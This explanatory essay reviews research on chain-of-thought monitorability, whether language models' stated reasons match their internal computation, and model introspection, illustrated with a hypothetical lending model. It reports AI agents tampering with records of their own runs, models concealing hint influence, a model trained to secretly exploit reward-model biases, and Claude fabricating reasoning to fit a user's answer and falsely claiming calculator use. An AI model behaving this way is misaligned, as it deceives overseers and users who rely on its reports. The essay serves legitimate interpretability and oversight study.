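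In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document describing the model's capabilities and risks, OpenAI acknowledges "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. Davies and Bearman (2026) quote this in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, alongside similar concerns from Anthropic about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind has said that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remains legible and informative.

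General progress seems to be part of the cause. OpenAI's November study found that models do more without writing out their reasoning when the base model, the model before it learns to act as an assistant, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so developers try to reduce it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same relationship and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures. If the relationship holds, improving models in the usual way also makes their written reasoning less necessary.

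Design may also play a part. Davies and Bearman cite media reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. A looped model passes its numbers through the same layers several times before it produces each token. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally loops through them four times, so each token gets 48 × 4 = 192 layers of computation. Looping lets the model do more computation before it has to write anything down.

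Wang and colleagues tested whether looping makes the reasoning less informative. They changed the number of loops in Ouro models while keeping the weights the same, which separates the effect of looping from every other difference between models. They planted hints and told the models to conceal their influence. The table shows the scores for the smaller model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, with the correction described earlier.

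| Type of question | Score with 4 loops | Score with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On five other kinds of task, looping made little consistent difference, and looped models did not do systematically worse than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Wang and colleagues conclude that more looping can make the reasoning less informative on some tasks, but that a looped design doesn't by itself make a model hard to monitor. Ouro has at most 2.6 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which is presumably much larger.

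Some examples suggest that with more loops, a model may use the user's guess as an independent check on an answer it has worked out itself. If so, saying little about the guess would be less misleading than the score implies. But the score covers only questions on which the guess made the model right more often, so the guess must sometimes have been more than a check.

Written reasoning is still useful. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own runs, and their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. This is encouraging, although people are also most likely to find the transparent attempts. The Institute still considers monitoring worthwhile, particularly where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

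### Summaries and hidden reasoning

Users of a commercial model often see only a summary of the text these experiments examine. Li and colleagues note that a summary can remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Suppose the lender's model first writes that the mortgage is affordable, then mentions the neighbourhood, drops the subject, and settles on the 43%. A summary might give only the final reason, that the payment is too high a share of income. That would be a fair account of the conclusion, but it would omit the mention of the neighbourhood, which is the passage an auditor would want to read.

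The final explanation in the letter goes through a further stage, in which the provider may favour clarity, company policy or persuasion over accuracy. Li and colleagues tested only open models with complete reasoning, so they did not measure how much summaries lose. But even if the full reasoning always mentioned the hint, a summary might not, so a hint test on the full text is weak evidence of what a customer can learn from the summary.

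Developers have reasons to keep the full text private. Davies and Bearman mention that competitors could train their own models on it, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information. Korbak and colleagues warn that if users could read the reasoning, companies would come under pressure to train it to look safe, which could make it uninformative. They make no recommendation about showing it to the public.

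### What developers could disclose

Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five things. The first is the full reasoning, given to qualified outsiders along with the design details that would show whether the model still needs to write out its reasoning. The others are scores for how easily a person can follow the reasoning and for how faithful it is, the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor, and how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone. They chose these from 21 candidates by rating how informative each would be and how practical it would be to report and verify.

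Davies and Bearman then examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. No company had reported all five, but each had been reported by at least one, so none of them is impossible to report. The existing figures come mainly from the companies' own private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat, so Davies and Bearman also want an audit by evaluators working inside the companies or by an independent organisation.

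They hope that publication would hurt a company's reputation if it let monitorability decline, and would assure each company that its rivals were making the same sacrifices. Their own example suggests that this pressure has limits. OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra drew a lot of criticism, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

Davies and Bearman also leave the choice of test to the developers, so that they can adopt better methods and have less opportunity to game a fixed one. As a result, the scores may not be comparable. Anthropic could have reported a faithfulness of 25% or 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, depending on which hints it counted. A lender could not use either figure to work out how often the model's reasoning mentions an applicant's neighbourhood when the neighbourhood has changed the decision. It would have to measure this by adding neighbourhoods to its own applications and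 counting the mentions in cases where the decision changed.

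## Do stated reasons match what is measured inside the model?

The lender could count mentions to learn how often the reasoning leaves out the neighbourhood, but not what the model did with it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that when an explanation omits a known influence, the text fits two accounts equally well. The model may have composed the explanation without drawing on that influence, or the influence may have shaped the explanation without appearing in it. To tell which happened, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity, so they need access to more than its replies.

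### Three ways to look inside

A probe is a simple formula that predicts one fact from a model's internal activity. Researchers run the model on many inputs, record the numbers at one layer, and fit the formula to them. If the probe also works on new inputs, the activity contained that information. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used probes on a model adding three-digit numbers. In the first eight layers, they predicted the sum hardly better than chance, but from layer 19 onwards they were almost always right.

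The model may not use the information that a probe finds. A probe would probably find an applicant's postcode in the lender's model even if the postcode had no effect on the decision, because the application includes it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that in research on arithmetic, probes had detected carried digits but nobody had shown that the model used them.

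In an intervention, researchers change part of a model's internal activity and see whether the output changes, which tests whether the model uses that activity. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Claude correctly gave Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the activity representing Texas with activity representing California, it answered Sacramento. The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step about the state, which Claude had not written down.

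An attribution graph helps researchers find such steps. A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model that imitates parts of the original with units that are easier to interpret, called features. Researchers label a feature by reading texts on which it is active, so one that responds to texts about Texas gets the label "Texas". The graph shows which features contributed to which others between the question and the answer. Because it describes the replacement model, it gives only a hypothesis about the original, which researchers can test with interventions.

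### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used these methods to study how Claude adds 36 and 59. The graph showed two paths working at the same time. One estimated the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other computed the last digit, 5, from 6 plus 9. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Claude's answer.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Claude predict the year 1995, because a volume's year is its number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests.

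The researchers then asked Claude how it had found 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before.

Lindsey and colleagues think Claude's explanation of addition differs from the method it uses because it learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which presumably describe the method taught in schools. It learned to add through weight adjustments that made its predictions more accurate. Neither process required the explanation to describe the method Claude used.

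Claude's explanation fully justifies its answer, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm that the sum is 95. It would also do well in a counterfactual test. If a tester changed 59 to 58, the carrying method Claude describes would give 94, and Claude would also answer 94 as long as it added correctly. Correct methods of addition always give the same answer, so an outside observer could tell which one Claude was using only from its mistakes.

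### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced written reasoning. In one problem, Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly, but it gave 0.8, which is what the cosine would have to be for the user's answer to be right. (It is actually about 0.76 in radians and 0.92 in degrees.)

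The graph showed that Claude had started from the user's suggested answer, 4, and divided it by the 5 it was about to multiply by to get 0.8, although its written reasoning presented 4 as the result of the calculation. Suppressing the features for either the 4 or the 5 made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

When given no suggested answer, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers couldn't rule out that their method had missed one.

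For the square root of 0.64, however, Claude did perform the steps it stated. The graph showed it finding 8 as the square root of 64, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. A single model can therefore use much the same style for true and false accounts of how it reached an answer.

A medical example shows that an explanation given after an answer can also be accurate. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked Claude which other symptom to ask about. Claude chose visual disturbances and explained that her symptoms suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question didn't name preeclampsia, but features representing it were active before Claude answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder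 problems that Claude had also considered.

In another case, Claude recommended asking a breathless man with swollen ankles about chest pain, and explained that the answer would significantly change how a doctor evaluated him. The graph included features for heart failure and for blocked coronary arteries, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

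### Checking many explanations

Tracing a single answer takes a lot of work, so *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking explanations in bulk. A language model extracts the concepts an explanation names, and the researchers look for each one inside the model being tested.

The researchers first used questions that require an intermediate fact. To name the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can identify the director, Ingmar Bergman, and then his country, Sweden. If the explanation named Bergman, the researchers checked whether they could read his name from the model's internal activity while it processed the question.

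They also had models sort news articles and legal documents into categories. In these tasks, they tested whether the model used a concept by gradually erasing it from the model's activity and measuring how the probability of the model's answer changed. The table shows how often the named concepts passed these tests when the model's answer was correct.

| Model | Intermediate fact present | Concepts that affected the answer, news | Concepts that affected the answer, legal documents |
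|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.4% | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.8% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.8% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.1% | 86.6% | 94.8% |

A failure in the first column may mean that the model took a shortcut, such as a direct association between *Persona* and Sweden, or that the method missed a fact that was there. The models answered at most 22.3% of these questions correctly, so the column covers only a small part of what they did.

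A bigger limitation is that the method can detect irrelevant concepts that an explanation cites but not important ones that it omits, because the score is the share of *named* concepts that pass. If the lender's model used both income and postcode but its explanation named only income, the explanation would score 100%.

### When an intervention proves too little

Eftekharizadeh tested whether an explanation draws on an influence that it doesn't name. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When explaining their answers, two of these models mentioned the expert less than 2% of the time, and the third did so 6.4% of the time.

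A formula fitted to the models' activity identified very accurately which option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh then altered that part of the activity and measured how the start of the explanation changed. In the strongest case, the effect was clear and larger than the effect of altering the activity in a random direction. This appears to show that the explanation depended on the expert's opinion.

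But Eftekharizadeh also fitted the formula to scrambled labels, which removed its link to the expert's choice. Altering the activity along the resulting direction still produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on what the expert had said. Another intervention copied activity from the moment of decision into the explanation. It moved the measured output by 0.194 when the copied activity came from the same question with the same expert choice, and by 0.189 when it came from a version in which the expert had chosen a different wrong option.

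Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the use of the expert's opinion is "not established", because the explanation could have used it in a way these interventions missed. A fourth, smaller model passed the test on one measure, but that result is weakened because the real and scrambled interventions changed the activity by different amounts.

### Models with planted preferences

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by creating the cause themselves. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters, each making one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of the five attributes.

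The character prefers the option with the higher weighted total. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for natural light and −40 for size, ignoring the other attributes. On a scale from 0 to 1, condo A scores 0.9 for light and 0.2 for size, and condo B scores 0.4 and 0.8:

A: 60 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.2 = 46

B: 60 × 0.4 − 40 × 0.8 = −8

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, such as "Macbeth would choose A", without showing them the attribute weights behind those choices. The models' later choices followed the planted weights closely (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

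| Comparison with the weights behind the models' choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original models, without planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is the important control. It shows that guesses based on what most people want, such as that Macbeth wants a large condo, were almost useless for random weights. The trained models also couldn't infer their weights by rereading their choices, because those were in other conversations. The final correlations are within the range people achieved in similar experiments by Morris and colleagues.

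Training on accurate reports also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had planted. When the models chose for new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

This is some of the best evidence that a model's account of its reasons can be informative. But Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights from the models' choices without looking inside the models, so they showed only that the reports matched a pattern in behaviour. They say they don't know whether the models introspected. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls the experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but notes that the models may have learned a fact about each character's preferences in training and retrieved it when asked. Such a report could be accurate without coming from the process that makes the choice.

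### Does the report share a cause with the decision?

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested this on open models. They distinguish accurate reports from grounded ones, which arise from the process they describe. They repeated the training on Qwen3 32B and saved copies along the way. An early copy already chose well, and its choices correlated 0.82 with the planted weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the weights it was using. In a later copy, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything.

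Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained adjustments layer by layer and found that the later copy stored the preferences about five or six layers earlier. They suspect that this shift let the model's existing machinery for describing things use the preferences. In support of this, a smaller model that couldn't report its preferences after ordinary training reported them much better when the researchers trained only its earlier layers.

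The researchers then created 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the same new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Interventions supported this result. When the researchers kept only the components most important for one task and tested the model on the other, the accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

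This test doesn't require anyone to read the report, so it might eventually help with claims that people can't otherwise check. It isn't yet reliable for individual models because the scores vary too much. A score of 0.15 would be about 0.7 standard deviations from the average of either group. Atkinson and colleagues also suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", a model whose report is true but has a different source from its choices. A lender's model would also be one if it decided on income and cited income only because refusal letters usually do.

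None of these models had a reason to hide its preferences. Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to secretly exploit known biases in the systems that score AI replies during training. The training penalised it for mentioning this aim. A feature representing the biases was active in all 100 conversations that Lindsey and colleagues tested, whatever the subject. The model often ended its poems with an extra verse about the poem itself, because text it was trained on described the scoring systems as favouring this. Suppressing the features related to the biases cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

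The secret aim explained less of the same model's advice on soup. The model recommended chocolate, which the scoring systems supposedly also rewarded, as the best ingredient. The features for the biases played only a small part in this answer, which came mostly from a direct habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes. If the model had admitted to aiming for high scores, that would have explained the poem much more fully than the soup.

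### Explanations trained on internal measurements

If researchers can measure what happens inside a model, they can also train it to report the results. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, which would make such training pointless. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, by Li and colleagues, tested this kind of training on three kinds of question.

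One kind of question was about what a feature represents. For a feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer would be "city names". Another kind was about what would happen if researchers replaced some of the model's activity. For example, copying activity from a sentence about Rome into one about Paris might change the model's answer from France to Italy. The last kind was about whether removing a hint from an exam question would change the model's answer, and to what.

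For the last two, the researchers trained both Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict what would happen to Qwen3 8B. The table shows how often each model gave a completely correct answer.

| Model giving the explanation | Replaced activity | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The trained Qwen did better than the outsider on both, so training seems to use something a model has and an outsider lacks. But this may not be knowledge of its own workings. To predict what it would answer without the hint, Qwen could work through the question again, leaving the hint out. Plunkett and colleagues call this self-simulation when discussing earlier research in which models predicted their own outputs. Self-simulation would be useful, but it wouldn't tell anyone why the model answers as it does.

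The results for features also suggest that explaining a model well depends more on having similar internal activity than on being the same model. When several models described the features of Llama 3.1 8B, the model itself scored 76.2 out of 100 and its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0, which isn't a significant difference. Qwen scored 70.3, and a Llama model almost nine times larger scored at most 74.1.

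Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to describe it, so the copy was reporting on what it had been before training, not strictly on itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, warns that training models to report honestly on their processing can make them less capable in general, and that models can sound confident about computations they haven't learned to analyse.

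Other researchers train a separate system to put a model's internal activity into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about this activity and found that they matched or beat other methods on auditing tests. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system to describe the activity without labelled examples. These tools are much easier to use than a graph of features, but they produce fluent text that someone has to check, just as the original model does. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that one group tested such oracles on safety tasks and found about half of their free-text answers too generic to check.

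### How much the instruments miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did. The sum and cosine examples therefore show that a model's account of how it reached an answer can be false, but not how often this happens. Both examples also come from a model that is now two years old.

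The graphs leave out some information relevant to a model's reasons. The method doesn't explain attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words it draws on at each step. In the cosine problem, the graph showed how Claude used the suggested answer but not why it used it. Lindsey and colleagues suspect a tendency to please the user, but they couldn't trace one.

They also had a good idea of what they would find in that problem before they looked, but an auditor of the lender's model might not know what to look for. She could suppress the activity representing postcodes and see whether the refusals changed, but she would need to suspect postcodes first, just as she would if she tested the model by editing applications.

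### What counts as having a reason?

To check whether a stated reason matches what happened inside a model, researchers have to decide what the reason would look like there. This is hard even when the stated reason is as simple as carrying a 1. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how Llama 3.1 8B adds by representing numbers as positions on several circles, like the hands of clocks running at different speeds. On a circle with a period of 10, 36 and 46 share a position, so this circle gives only the last digit. Other circles have periods of 2, 5, 20, 50 and 100. No single circle's computation is the addition, because each leaves the answer ambiguous and only together do they determine it.

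Someone could therefore object that comparing stated reasons with circuits is a mistake. When a person says she carried the 1, she isn't describing her neurons, and nobody would call her a liar if a brain scan showed no neuron for carrying. On this view, a reason is a higher-level pattern that many mechanisms could produce. Zerilli's use of the intentional stance fits this view, since under that stance an explanation is judged by how well it predicts what a system will do. Claude's account of its sum would then be acceptable, because Claude behaves as if it carried the 1.

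A higher-level explanation of what a model does still implies something about what happens inside it, even though, as the objection says, a reason needn't correspond to one feature or one place in the network. For example, if a model carries the one when it adds two numbers, some internal state, however spread out, should depend on whether the last digits add up to 10 or more. Changing that state should change the tens digit of the answer accordingly.

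*MIB* (2025), a set of tests for interpretability methods, looked for such a state in a Llama model. The researchers swapped the model's internal activity between sums with a carry and sums without one. At first, the middle layers seemed to contain the state, but the match failed completely on randomly chosen sums. The swapped activity probably contained something that merely went along with carrying in the first set of sums.

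Carrying may better describe how models add in other cases. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied longer sums of three numbers and found that when the model made a mistake, its activity usually still contained the correct total for each column, and the error was mostly in a hidden state representing the carry. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that separate circuits handle each digit and suggests that other mechanisms handle the carries. So "I carried the 1" could be roughly true of one model on one kind of sum and false of another, and researchers can investigate which.

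A false explanation of a mortgage decision is harder to defend on the higher-level view. Many different mechanisms could fit the explanation "her payment was too high a share of her income", but all of them should respond to the size of the payment relative to income, and none should refuse her because of her postcode. If researchers, using suitable controls, changed only the model's internal representation of the postcode and the refusal became an approval, the stated reason couldn't be the whole reason at any level of description.

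## Can a model observe its own internal states?

Researchers who can alter the lender's model may be able to find out whether the postcode led to the refusal, but the applicant can only ask the model. Its answer would be better evidence if it could observe its own processing. If it can't, it could give a true account only by inferring a likely cause from the application (as any reader could), by repeating something it learned in training (such as that refusal letters usually cite income), or by luck.

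A model's account of its internal state can be accurate without depending on that state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned to say so, without inspecting its own design.

People seem to be better at observing some of their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain what philosophers call privileged access. You can feel that you are hungry, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or medical measurements.

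### What counts as introspection

Two of Lindsey's four criteria for an introspective report are that it must be accurate and that it must be grounded. A report is grounded if a different internal state would have led to a different report. The model's statement that it is a transformer is accurate but not grounded.

His third criterion, internality, requires the state to affect the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. If a model notices from its odd recent replies that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules, that is useful but doesn't meet the criterion, because anyone reading the conversation could notice the same thing.

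The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register something about its own state before reporting that state. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it is inclined to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model starts with "I am thinking about", and the inclination supplies the last word. This report is accurate and has an internal cause, but the model registered nothing about its state until it produced the word. Lindsey admits that his experiments provide only indirect evidence on this criterion.

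### Is a causal link enough?

Comsa and Shanahan proposed a weaker definition of introspection in 2025, under which a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and a causal process connects it to the state it describes. Their example involved temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. A model wrote a sentence about elephants, then judged from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low.

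Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature, wakes her and shows her the thermometer, and she correctly says that she has a fever. Her temperature caused her report, but she didn't introspect. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that a model introspects only if its method of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with equal or less computation.

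They then tested four models from OpenAI and Google at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models wrote factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. They judged their own temperature no better than other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence, and none did better than chance.

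Privileged access is the more useful standard for the mortgage applicant. If the model only infers why it refused her, an auditor could make the same inference without asking it. But this standard depends on what outsiders can do. If researchers found a more reliable way to read a model's state that used less computation, the model would no longer count as introspecting, even though nothing inside it had changed.

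Other evidence for privileged access comes from models that predict their own behaviour. As Lindsey recounts, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the same behaviour. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did. But Song and others later found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain.

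Lindsey prefers to call a model's ability to predict itself self-modelling or self-simulation, and keeps the word "introspection" for access to current internal states.

In *The Quine Test* (2026), models described themselves better than another model did, but only because they had different information and instructions. The test scores how well a description of a model captures its choices. Models' descriptions of themselves scored 0.904, while descriptions that another model wrote after seeing 90 of their choices scored 0.771. When the models described themselves from the same 90 choices, they scored 0.781, which wasn't reliably different from the other model's score. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations doesn't come from such a difference, because both explainers saw the same question, but it could still come from similarity.

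### Putting a concept into the model

Conversation alone can't show whether a model introspects, because an invented report can read just like a real one. Lindsey therefore changed the internal activity of Claude models directly and tested whether their reports changed with it. For each of 50 words, such as "bread", he recorded the activity at one layer just before the model responded to a request to talk about the word. He then subtracted the average activity for other words, which left a pattern roughly representing the concept. Adding this pattern while the model processes a different text is called concept injection:

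*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original activity, *v* is the pattern for the concept, and *α* is the strength of the injection.

Researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The prompt was the same with and without an injection, so the model couldn't infer the answer from the wording.

A model injected with a concept tends to talk about that concept, and could discover the injection by reading its own words. In one trial, the model denied noticing anything, unexpectedly wrote "amphitheaters", and then changed its answer. To exclude such cases, Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

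Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the best of the models tested, identified the injected concept about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. Neither reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Weak injections often went unnoticed, and with very strong ones the concept dominated the reply. After an injection of "dust", for example, the model claimed there was a faint speck of dust.

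With this record, a "yes" from the model is much more informative than a "no". Suppose half of the trials contain an injection, and the model notices 20% of them and never raises a false alarm. A "yes" then settles the matter, but a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

If a lender's model were this good at detecting the influence of a postcode, its denial would tell the applicant very little.

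Lindsey tested several simpler explanations. Injections didn't increase the model's yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, which counts against a general bias toward yes. To check whether the model said yes just so it could talk about the concept, he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of the injections. Random patterns worked less well than concepts, and the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials even at a much higher strength.

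Explaining the setup to the model affected the results. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

In another of his experiments, the model had to do something closer to explaining a choice. He gave Opus 4.1 an unrelated sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and put a random word such as "bread" into its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the reply, it more often accepted the word as its own. Injecting the concept after the reply didn't have this effect.

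So the model was apparently using its earlier activity as well as the conversation. This goes beyond Wu's experiments, in which models could reject a false claim about their choice by rereading the choice. Yet when the model accepted the planted word, it also made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind, so it could use an internal state and still give a false account of where that state came from.

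### Noticing that something is unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could get these results by detecting that something was odd, without detecting an intervention as such, because the model's activity was unusual in every trial where a researcher altered it.

Researchers tested whether models could distinguish an injected concept from an unusual state caused by the text alone. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected real injections with few false alarms, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention. Gemma 3 27B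 also failed to distinguish injections from manipulated text.

These results may not apply to Claude, since nobody outside Anthropic can inject concepts into it. The researchers also think models could probably learn to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

For Singh and colleagues, a model's correct report that its activations were altered wouldn't be enough to show introspection. A short program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold, and it would be right without representing its own state in any interesting sense. Dependence on internal activity isn't enough either, because all of a language model's answers depend on it. A model uses its representation of a film review to classify the review as positive, for example, and nobody calls that introspection. On Singh and colleagues' account, a model would need internal representations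 about its other representations, and behaviour alone can't establish that it has them.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal change and doesn't merely translate it into words. This part of the dispute is mostly about how strictly to define "introspection". Whether the model can identify the anomaly matters more.

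A model often can't observe its own internal states. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 53.9% of usable replies but named the right concept in only 13.9%. The rates for Llama 3.1 405B were 31.7% and 12.9%. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time.

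If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, but these were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect an anomaly without much access to its content, and that when they name the concept correctly, they do so mainly because the injection pushes them to talk about it. Both researchers compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view, in that the models detect a real event but invent an account of what it was.

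Some of the detections were also doubtful. At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to report an injection in a *different* model as in itself. Even at a layer without this problem, a strong injection led Qwen to say, 29% of the time, that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of these reports.

### Asking where instead of whether

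Researchers can avoid a model's tendency to say yes by asking where a change occurred rather than whether one did. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activity during one of them, and asked which it was. Before any training as an assistant, the model was right 89.6% of the time with the most favourable settings, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

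This is much better than 20%, but the task may be much easier. A probe of the model's activity identified the altered sentence 99.1% of the time. Early in training, the probe was already right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were still at chance. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, which is better than chance.

An injection four times as large as the normal activity evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can report this trace without wider access to its own computation. The result also depended heavily on the setup. Accuracy fell to 37.7% when they altered a slightly later layer, so a model that fails one such test might pass another.

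### A question can disturb the state it asks about

Injected concepts are artificial, so Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, examined how well models report states that arise in ordinary conversation. They studied eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, over 100 conversations each. They trained probes to measure states such as happiness and interest, then interrupted each conversation at every turn to ask the model to rate a state from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was right then.

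The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. Where that relationship was reliable, the earlier state explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 14% for the state at the start of the answer. The probe's reading changed considerably between these points, and differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from the reading at the same point in the undisturbed conversation.

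A neutral question about the length of the last reply changed the reading as much as a question about feelings did, so the disturbance didn't come from asking about feelings, and any abrupt question may cause it. A similar problem could arise when the applicant asks the lender's model why it refused her, because her question helped create the state the model answers from.

The models' ratings depended on internal information. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activity towards happiness, for instance, its happiness rating usually rose. That would count in favour of introspection under Comsa and Shanahan's definition. But the rating was most closely related to the state being rated in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Larger models weren't better at this.

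The researchers used one wording for each question and didn't let the models reason before answering, so other ways of asking might work better. The model's earlier activity is also still available when it answers. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that their models used it, though Lindsey's experiment with planted words suggests that Opus 4.1 can sometimes do so. An auditor would need to show that a report follows the model's state at the time of the decision, not just that it correlates with the state during the answer.
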